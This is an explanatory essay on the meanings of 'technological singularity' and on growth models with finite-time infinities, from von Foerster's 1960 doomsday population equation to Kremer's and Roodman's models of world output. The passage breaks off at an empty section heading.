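# The Meanings of "Singularity" and the Limits on Each: Runaway Growth, Intelligence Explosions and Prediction Horizons

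## What "singularity" has meant, and the growth equations behind it

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical progress, or the machines it produces, changes human life so quickly or so thoroughly that the present order cannot continue. The earliest well-known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form the two men knew.

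That is a single paraphrased sentence, with no argument and no mention of thinking machines. Ulam puts it directly after a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the conversation may have been about the fate of science as much as anything else. The word may come from the branch of mathematics called complex analysis, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no value at all, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as a sort of "analytic continuation", the technique from the same branch for extending a function beyond the region where one knows it. Such an extension breaks down at a singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, traces the word instead to black holes, at whose centre quantities such as density become infinite or meaningless.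 That reading fits later writers, who speak of event horizons, better than it fits two mathematicians in the 1950s.

### Nine meanings and three schools

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2010) collects nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature. One is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Self-improving technology is the narrower claim that better tools help people build even better tools faster. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, smarter systems make themselves smarter still. Some writers mean only the arrival of superintelligence, minds well beyond the human level, whether or not it comes from self-improvement. Others, following the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, mean a prediction horizon, past which people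 cannot foresee events from what they now know.

The remaining four meanings are less familiar. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humans. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis forces a different pattern. An inflexion point is when growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow. Infinite progress means the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time.

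Sandberg sorts these meanings into three main groups, which are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The grouping is useful but leaves out infinite progress and the complexity disaster, which both have substantial mathematics behind them. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, which is presumably why it is left out. Yet equations that reach infinity at a definite date are common in the study of growth. One that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 gives an infinite world population in November 2026, and some models of economic output and of cities also reach infinity at a definite date. Researchers can write such equations without believing in the infinity, and several interpret it as a sign of a coming crisis, the complexity disaster.

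"Growth singularity" is a convenient name for this sense. It needs separate treatment because it doesn't require a machine to design anything or a mind to surpass the human one, and because researchers can check the curve against centuries of data. It also faces its own objection, that nothing on a finite planet becomes infinite. Sandberg complains that people hear the word "singularity", assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

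Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, had already split the discussion into the same three groups, which he called schools. For each school, he separated a core claim from a strong one. He credits Vinge with coining the word, although Ulam's sentence predates Vinge's 1993 essay by 35 years.

The core claim of accelerating change is that technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the pace of change rises, while people expect only about as much change ahead as they have lived through. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky calls the prediction horizon the event horizon. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, since anyone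 who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level. The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability rises far above the human level before it reaches physical limits.

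The core claims support each other, since accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, smarter minds speed up technology, and either makes for a strange future. The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is guessing what a superhuman mind will bring about. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because researchers that think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old curve predicts. Someone could hold the claims in turn, trusting the curve until the first such AI arrives and something else afterward, but then the curve couldn't date anything after that arrival.

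Eden breaks the term down differently, into superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, and holds that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes all three. This may describe the literature well enough, but it is less useful for testing claims, because grouping them makes it easy to mistake evidence of acceleration for evidence of the other two.

This kind of confusion is probably one reason some people stopped using the word. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer uses it much. Company leaders then brought it back, as Shivam describes in *AI singularity explained*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". In May 2026 Demis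 Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and in July Elon Musk and Altman each said that people were now in it.

These statements do not share a meaning. Altman's essay had described only a "larval version" of machines improving themselves, while ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took his July remark as a claim that AI had reached the threshold of improving itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, rejected the remark on a stricter definition, by which a machine must improve itself repeatedly and exceed human intelligence. They point out that current models cannot alter themselves while running, and that further training needs human-curated data. This objection applies more strongly to a machine that rewrites itself unaided than to the looser idea of AI speeding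 up the research that leads to its successor, which Riemer and Peter accept is happening in part. The scientist Gary Marcus complained, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that none of the executives had defined what they were claiming.

Official economists took up the idea in the same two years. In June 2025 the Dallas Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, published a chart of American output per head with scenarios to 2050. According to Thornhill's *Who's right about AI*, the central forecast was that AI might lift trend growth to 2.1% a year for ten years, but the chart also included a technological singularity, with a massive rise in output in the good case. Another line, which Moneywise notes is labelled "extinction", falls to zero. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to perform all human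 tasks would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but treats the matter as outside its scope. By September, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, President Trump wanted government documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", a related term with no theory of growth attached.

### Growth that feeds on itself

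Most of these meanings rest on a claim that something grows faster the more of it there is. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = k·x^p, x is the growing quantity (people, output, knowledge), dx/dt is the amount added per unit of time, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the quantity's growth depends on its current size. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = k·x^(p−1), which people usually quote as a percentage.

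When p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. At 2% a year x doubles about every 35 years for as long as the equation holds, and at every date it is still finite. When p is below 1 the percentage rate falls as x rises, so x keeps growing but more slowly than an exponential. When p is above 1 the percentage rate itself climbs. Growth of that sort is super-exponential, and the particular curve that this equation gives is hyperbolic: it reaches infinity at a finite date. (Other super-exponential curves never do, a class that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as neglected.)

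When p = 2, the growth rate of x doubles each time x doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If x starts out growing at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, so x reaches infinity 50 years after the start.

The general formula takes one more step. Let u stand for 1/x^(p−1), which shrinks as x grows and is zero when x is infinite. Under the growth equation, u falls by the same amount, (p−1)·k, in every unit of time. It therefore runs down in a straight line, and dividing its present value by its speed of fall gives the time left before x becomes infinite:

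time left = 1/((p−1)·g)

where g is today's growth rate. A rate of 2% is a reasonable one to try, since US output per head has grown at about 1.9% a year since 1870 by the Dallas Fed's count. With p = 2 the time left is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. With p = 1.15 it is 1/(0.15 × 0.02), or about 333 years. With p = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the date never comes. The American record itself, with its fairly steady rate over a century and a half, looks much more like p = 1 than p = 2.

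Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that a singularity appears if the growth rate rises with any positive power of x, however small, which in the notation used here means any p above 1. Sandberg likewise says the field's most solid finding is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Both statements are correct, but they can mislead about dates. With p = 1.01 and growth of 2% a year, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and few people would base plans on an equation over that long a period.

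The exponent p also determines how much of the remaining time, u, a given amount of growth takes. For x to grow M-fold, u must fall to 1/M^(p−1) of its present value, so the growth takes a share 1 − 1/M^(p−1) of the remaining time. A 1,000-fold rise takes 99.9% of it when p = 2 and about 65% when p = 1.15. The table gives the waiting times from a starting rate of 2% a year.

| Growth exponent | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Infinity |
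|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 345 years | 691 years | never |
| p = 1.15 | 215 years | 291 years | 333 years |
| p = 2 | 50 years less 18 days | 50 years less 26 minutes | 50 years |

If a physical limit stops the growth, placing that limit at a million times the present level instead of 1,000 times delays the stopping date by only 18 days when p = 2, but by 76 years when p = 1.15. The common reply that physics forbids infinite growth is correct, but it barely changes the predicted date when p is large and the limit is distant. It matters more when p is only a little above 1. On the p = 1.15 curve, a quantity that has grown 1,000-fold is growing at about 5.6% a year and is still 118 years from the singularity, so a limit at that height would stop it long before the curve looked like a singularity.

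### What an infinite value means

The standard way to write a limit into a growth equation is the logistic curve:

dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)

K is the ceiling on x. The growth rate is r·(K − x), which falls linearly as x rises. While x is small, the curve is nearly exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below its initial value, so the ceiling is hard to detect in early data. The yearly addition is largest when x reaches half of K, which is the inflexion point in Sandberg's list, and then shrinks as x approaches K.

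Johansen and Sornette start from this same curve and show that a limit can speed up growth instead of capping it if the growing quantity raises the limit fast enough. For a human population, K is the number of people the land can support, and people have raised it with tools, farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If K grows in proportion to the population raised to a power greater than 1, it soon becomes much larger than the population, and the braking term stops mattering. Growth then follows dx/dt = k·x^p, with p above 1.

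Economists have often treated an infinity as a reason to discard an equation. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, discusses two of them, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that knowledge neither become infinite in a finite time nor start from nothing at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 fails the first test and an exponent below 1 fails the second, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, passes both. Sandberg objects that the tests assume the equation holds for all time, which is a strong assumption for a highly abstract model. He also suggests that where research has economies of scale, the infinity might count as a prediction that something like a singularity could happen in the real world.

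Sandberg observes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which only mark where the theories stop applying. Johansen and Sornette regard mathematical singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They also give the example of the curve x = e^(t·x), whose slope becomes infinite at a time of about 0.37, although x itself reaches only about 2.72.

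If the equation must fail before its date, as this defence holds, then the date is only the latest point by which the old pattern has to end. The equation does not show what comes next, which could be a levelling off, a collapse or another kind of growth. Support for the model has to come from its fit to ordinary years, as Sandberg himself says, and he warns that people inclined to believe in a singularity are more likely to fit curves that contain one. An infinite value is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

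### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling is the simplest thing that could end the old pattern of growth. It may be fixed, like K in the logistic curve, or it may rise too slowly to sustain the growth. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grew only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually exceeds a cube. Ceilings take effect late, and the table shows that a high one can leave nearly all of the preceding growth unchanged.

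A bottleneck, an input that does not grow along with the rest, can act much earlier because it changes the exponent. Suppose the yearly addition to x varies with the number of machines and the number of people, each raised to the power 0.6. If both numbers rise in proportion to x, the exponents add up to p = 1.2, and growth that starts at 2% a year reaches a singularity in 250 years. If the number of people stays fixed, p is only 0.6 and the growth rate declines from then on, so x still grows without limit but never becomes infinite in finite time. A fixed input does not always prevent a singularity. Sandberg describes a model in which technology can reach infinity with a constant population, provided that the exponents on existing technology and on capital sum to more than 1. But if the inputs cannot replace one another at all, the scarce one sets a ceiling on output.

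The growth equation also assumes that every gain immediately contributes to further growth. In practice there is a delay, because it takes time to raise children, build a factory or train the next AI system. On the p = 2 curve, once x has grown 1,000-fold, the next doubling takes nine days and the one after it less than five. A process with a minimum generation time of a year cannot keep doubling that fast, however abundant its materials. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states that growth can be singular only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

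Output or machine ability could keep rising smoothly even if nobody had the information to predict where it would lead. Prediction can also fail without superhuman minds. With growth at 2% a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity 500 years away and an exponent of 1.2 puts it 250 years away, and historical data may be too noisy to distinguish the two. Sandberg mentions Kay Hamacher's model of an ordinary market, in which prices and quantities adjust to each other step by step. For some shapes of supply and demand, the result is chaotic, and small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless.

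## World population: the 1960 equation that reached infinity in 2026

The best-known growth singularity comes from a paper published in *Science* in November 1960 by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve reached infinity late in 2026, on Friday 13 November according to their title. That day has passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, cites a UN count of about 8.3 billion people alive. The equation matched the real population fairly well for three decades after publication, and the reason it then failed is reasonably clear.

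### Why growth might speed up with numbers

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" begins with a population in paradise, with unlimited food, no dangers and no harmful contact between its members. The population's growth rate, called productivity and written as *a*, is the birth rate minus the death rate. In paradise *a* is constant, so growth is exponential. Outside it, biologists usually assume that *a* falls as the population grows, because crowding makes animals compete for food and makes them easier for predators to find. If *a* falls in a straight line, the population follows the logistic curve, which had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

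Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well. In terms of game theory, such creatures play a game with many players in which one's gain is almost always another's loss. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may also be a more effective one, in which case a rises with numbers. As evidence the authors mentioned the long build-up of human society, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. This is suggestive at most, since none of it measures how much a coalition gains from an extra member. (The economist Michael Kremer later explained the same curve through the growth of technology.)

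They then put the idea into an equation:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. (This k is not the constant in dx/dt = k·x^p.) The population adds a·N people a year, so

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

and the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the time left until the infinity and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. The growth rate at any moment is simply k/τ, so it climbs faster and faster as the date approaches.

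### The fit

To test the equation, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out figures that seemed merely to copy one another. The method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave

N = 1.79×10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates differ from the curve by about 7% (as a root mean square). That is close for a formula with three adjustable constants, though estimates for the early centuries are rough and a good match to them is worth less than a good match to a census.

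The fitted k was 0.990, with an error of 0.009, so the growth exponent is 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01. The paper introduced a as "a weak function of N", but the dependence is not weak, because this exponent makes a almost proportional to N. The doubling time is about half the time left until 2026. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years, the one after it 17 and the third 8.

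The authors were confident about extrapolating. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves needed to go only 4% beyond their last observation. But that figure is in years, which are a poor measure of distance on this curve. The population on the curve doubles slightly less than five times between the birth of Christ and 1960, and infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

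The equation also fits the distant past poorly. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is at least imaginable, but it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" anticipates this objection, arguing that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. This is a fair defence, but it concedes that the equation holds only over some range of conditions, and the paper says less about where that range might end in the future.

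The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with an error of 5.5 years either way, so the estimate runs from May 2021 to May 2032. The latest of those dates is still to come, but the curve is already much too high even if the infinity moves there. With the other constants unchanged, it gives about 22 billion people for 2024, when the UN estimate was 8.2 billion.

### Squeezed, not starved

The paper appeared during a dispute about population control between optimists, who thought food technology would keep up with any number of people, and pessimists, who expected exhausted resources and a poisoned environment. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food. Population had stayed near the curve through several technological revolutions, so they inferred that people had always developed the technology they needed and would continue to do so for at least three more generations.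 They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

At the start of 2026, the population on the curve averages about 3,900 people per square mile across all the land on Earth, somewhat denser than Bangladesh is now. The curve reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before it reaches infinity, so a limit set by physical space would hardly change the date.

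"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a "peoplo-stat", a device like a thermostat that would hold the population at a chosen level. The paper treated the choice of level as secondary. To keep any population constant, births must equal deaths, so the yearly birth rate per person must be one divided by the average lifespan. That means 20 births a year per 1,000 people for an average lifespan of 50 years, and about 14 for 70 years. Nobody proposed shortening lives, so the control had to work on births. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The paper predicted that this would get harder because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

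### The critics, and how far it was a joke

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Demographers also objected that the doubling time cannot fall below the nine months of a pregnancy, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), which cites a retrospective in *Science*. The objection is correct but does little to undermine the date, because the curve's doubling time drops below nine months only in May 2025, at about 120 billion people.

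A stronger version of the objection is that a population can never grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies. By 2020 the curve requires growth of 14.4% a year, or at least 144 births for every 1,000 people. If women of child-bearing age make up a quarter of the population, each must have a baby every 21 months, and from 2023 more than one a year. Because birth rates have a maximum, the hyperbolic growth would eventually have slowed to exponential growth at best. But a demographer who relied on this argument alone would have expected the curve to hold until well into this century.

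Harold Dorn went further in *Science* in 1962, where, The Week reports, he expected events to discredit the equation in record time. That took about thirty years, and MacEachern writes that the equation did better than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s.

The authors defended themselves in replies to the letters in 1961 and again in April 1962. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the 1962 reply as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is what would follow if a trend continued, whereas a forecast is a claim that it will continue. The subtitle of the 1960 paper did include an "if". But the authors also concluded in the paper "with considerable confidence" that technology, which was supposed to sustain the growth, would keep pace for three more generations, and that is a forecast.

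People have disagreed about how much of this von Foerster meant. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) took the date at face value in its headline, while Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe it and wanted to draw attention to a troubling trend. The date was his birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen called the date a joke that the science did not support, given the error of 5.5 years. The paper doesn't establish whether the fit happened to land within a few days of his birthday or somebody adjusted the date to match.

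Von Foerster's private papers show that he and his co-authors wrote partly for effect. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports that they first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then changed it to the funnier "squeezed". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, wrote all the replies to critics, although they appeared under three names. He mistook one humorous letter for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to rewrite shortly before publication when *Science* told him of his mistake.

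The argument resumed in 2026, when the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the 1960 paper in *Science*. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had described the model's successes and failure well but had missed its tongue-in-cheek nature. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says its larger point was that past data cannot predict a complex system that adapts and regulates itself.

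The two may be closer than this suggests, since Birchenall also called the projection a provocative warning rather than a literal prophecy, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Rocha's memory of the conversations deserves some weight, but in one respect his reading goes beyond the 1960 paper, which did not argue that a control on population would arise by itself. The paper described such a control as extraordinarily difficult to establish and urged people to build it before some outside force did the job. Most likely, the exact day was a joke and the curve was a serious warning about what would happen if nobody acted.

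### The curve against the count

The table compares the equation with UN population estimates. The last column is the yearly growth rate that the equation requires at that date.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |
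| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

For the first thirty years, the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. In July 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 Umpleby published a letter there titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve gives about 4.7 billion for 1987, but the UN marked the arrival of the five-billionth person that year.

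Accounts differ on when the equation stopped matching the actual population. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the equation was on track through 1973, Birchenall says the good fit ended around the 1980s, and MacEachern says the population began to fall behind in about 1993. In current UN estimates, the population crosses the equation's curve in 1993 or 1994, which agrees with MacEachern. By then the population had reached double the curve's 1960 value, almost exactly when the equation predicted. The equation predicted the next doubling by 2010, but it has still not happened.

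The growth rate, however, reveals a departure from the curve sooner than the total does, because a population that starts ahead of the curve can slow down for a long time before the curve catches up. The rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to an ABC News figure cited by IBTimes UK, when the curve required only about 1.5%. Putting the 1963 rate into the time-left formula would have moved the date of infinite population to 2006. After 1963 the rate fell while the population kept rising, the opposite of what the coalition argument predicts. In the 1980s, growth averaged about 1.8% a year, below the 2.4% required by the curve.

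So the feedback had stopped working within three years of the paper's publication, but this did not show in the population totals for another thirty years. Checks like Serrin's and Umpleby's, if they looked only at population size, were bound to make the equation look sound after its mechanism had failed.

### What ended the acceleration

The global birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, as MacEachern notes, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. Death rates have fallen too, so the population is still growing, but HuffPost Greece's *Θα έρθει το τέλος του κόσμου στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026;* (2026) reports that the growth rate was below 1% a year by 2020. Neither hunger nor lack of space caused the slowdown, so von Foerster and colleagues were right about starvation, at least.

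ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the five causes researchers most often give for falling birth rates. People planned their families and wanted fewer children, more women studied and had careers, and contraception became easier to get. More families lived in cities, where children cost more to raise. Fewer children died, so parents could have fewer and still be confident that some would reach adulthood. The list doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and the causes are hard to separate because women in cities are also more likely to have schooling and access to contraception.

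Two of these causes are a problem for the coalition argument in particular. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had cited the growth of cities as a sign that human cooperation was getting stronger, and lower child mortality is what a stronger coalition against nature should achieve. Both were supposed to raise productivity, and for a while they probably did, by reducing deaths. But they also gave parents reasons to have fewer children, even when society could support more. The equation has only one number, a, for births minus deaths, and it assumes that whatever helps people survive will keep raising that number.

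Cohen's criticism, in his interview with Gibbs, was that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but less so of the paper, which ends by recommending smaller families. What the authors left vague was who would do the choosing. They mentioned proposals for legislation and for heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and Time reported that von Foerster thought such a tax comparatively painless. (He had three.)

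In 1960 a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern's kinder interpretation is that von Foerster may have been betting on this, though he admits that one exchange of letters cannot prove it, and the taxes and legislation in the paper fit the idea poorly. Some governments, most notably China's, did restrict births by law, but birth rates also fell in many countries that never did. The result was not quite the peoplo-stat, because nobody set a target for the world as a whole.

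The equation is easy to repair after the fact. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the growth term by 1 − (N/M)^μ, where M is a maximum population and μ sets how abruptly growth slows as the population approaches it. Growth then stops at M, which removes the singularity. Several choices of the constants fit the recent data about equally well, so the data provide little evidence about the value of M. The post suggests reading M as the largest population that the Earth can support, but the slowdown came from families having fewer children, mostly in places where food was becoming easier to get. The corrected equation can therefore fit the slowdown even if no such limit caused it.

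The UN currently projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. This projection also depends on births, and the demographer Peter McDonald warns that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. The projected peak is about sixty years away, nearly as far off as the predicted infinity was in 1960.

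## World output: growth models from Kremer to Nordhaus

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster, whereas Michael Kremer derived almost the same equation from a theory of technology. His version is more useful than the 1960 fit because it sets out each step that must hold for growth to keep accelerating, including the one that failed. It also extends the analysis from population to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Population growth has roughly halved since the 1960s while output growth has slowed much less, so people continued to forecast a singularity in output long after one in population had become implausible.

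### Why growth might follow the square of population

An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, adds the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something. A population ten times as large then has ten times as many inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. The growth rate of technology, A, is therefore proportional to the population, N:

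(dA/dt)/A = c·N

where c is the research productivity of one person.

The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that people multiply until food runs short. Output is A·N^α, and α is below 1 because the amount of land stays the same. If α is 2/3, doubling the number of people raises output by only 59%, which leaves each of them about a fifth poorer. Population settles where income per head is just enough to keep it steady. Better technology makes room for more people at that income, and with α = 2/3 a 1% improvement supports about 3% more of them. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

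dN/dt = (c/(1−α))·N²

The growth exponent p is 2, against the 2.01 that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Ideas may get harder to find. Kremer considers a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = c·N·A^φ, which reduces to the original when φ = 1. When φ = 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of existing technology. This weakens the feedback between population and technology, but p falls only to about 1.67 because each improvement still brings more people to look for the next one.

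### The test on a million years of data

Kremer's population estimates run from one million BC, with perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*, to 1990. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with its growth rate over the period. The best-fitting line starts almost exactly at zero, rises by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between about 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the method.

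Much of the 92% comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose sharply. Kremer replies that the acceleration is much older. In his figures, population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The rate rises, but more slowly than his line predicts. The line gives growth of 0.089% a year for the 170 million people alive in the year 1, and with p = 2 the population should have become infinite around 1120. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests explain some of the shortfall, but not why population stood still between 200 and 400.

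Kremer's second test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have become more technologically advanced, and by 1500 they had.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Density from Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
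| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order on both.

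This is good evidence against the idea that technology speeds up by itself, regardless of population. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation, because four regions are a small sample and they differed in more than area. To match the Old World, Kremer has to make the feedback more than six times as strong as in his regressions, and the equation still gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual population density.

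### From people to output

For most of history people lived barely above subsistence, so output rose nearly in step with population. Later, income per head rose as well. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), income per head above subsistence was roughly proportional to population until 1973, so the total of this extra income was roughly proportional to the square of population. If population follows 1/τ, where τ is the time left until the singularity, the total extra income follows 1/τ². It reaches infinity on the same date as population, but its percentage growth rate is always twice as high, and its growth exponent is 1.5.

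*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) finds instead that the reciprocal of world output fell in a straight line, which means p = 2, until output began to drop below that path in the early 1900s. If output is growing 3% a year, the singularity is 33 years away with p = 2 and 67 years away with p = 1.5.

Smooth curves also leave out wars, plagues and luck. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to the growth equation, so a bad century can delay later growth. Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people at $400 each, and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He fitted the equation to this record and used it to simulate history 10,000 times. The actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

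Infinite output remains almost certain in Roodman's model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. The median year of explosion is 1527 in runs that start in 10,000 BC and 2047 in runs that start in 2019. The 2019 runs have a 95% range of 16 years either way and a 1 in 10^69 chance of no explosion. That probability accounts only for the shocks inside the equation and uncertainty about its constants, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form, which is far more likely than 1 in 10^69.

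Roodman checked for this by fitting the equation only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger jump than expected from the earlier data. All four values since 1990 were in the low part of the forecast range.

Recent growth has been well below what a singularity in 2047 would require. The outputs that Roodman quotes for the last years before 2047 imply an exponent of about 1.56. On a smooth curve with that exponent and date, world output should have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, and from that rate the same exponent gives a singularity around 2068. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* reached a similar figure by arguing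 that slow growth tends to follow slow growth, which Roodman's equation ignores. The commenter thought that allowing for this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median date of 2047. The world economy would have to be growing by about 8.5% a year now to be on the smooth curve. Roodman offers the estimate as an "outside view", a base rate from history to weigh against the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The estimate looks poor as a forecast of a date, but it makes it harder to assume that steady growth is the natural state of an economy, because steady growth covers so little of the historical record.

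### A few steps instead of a curve

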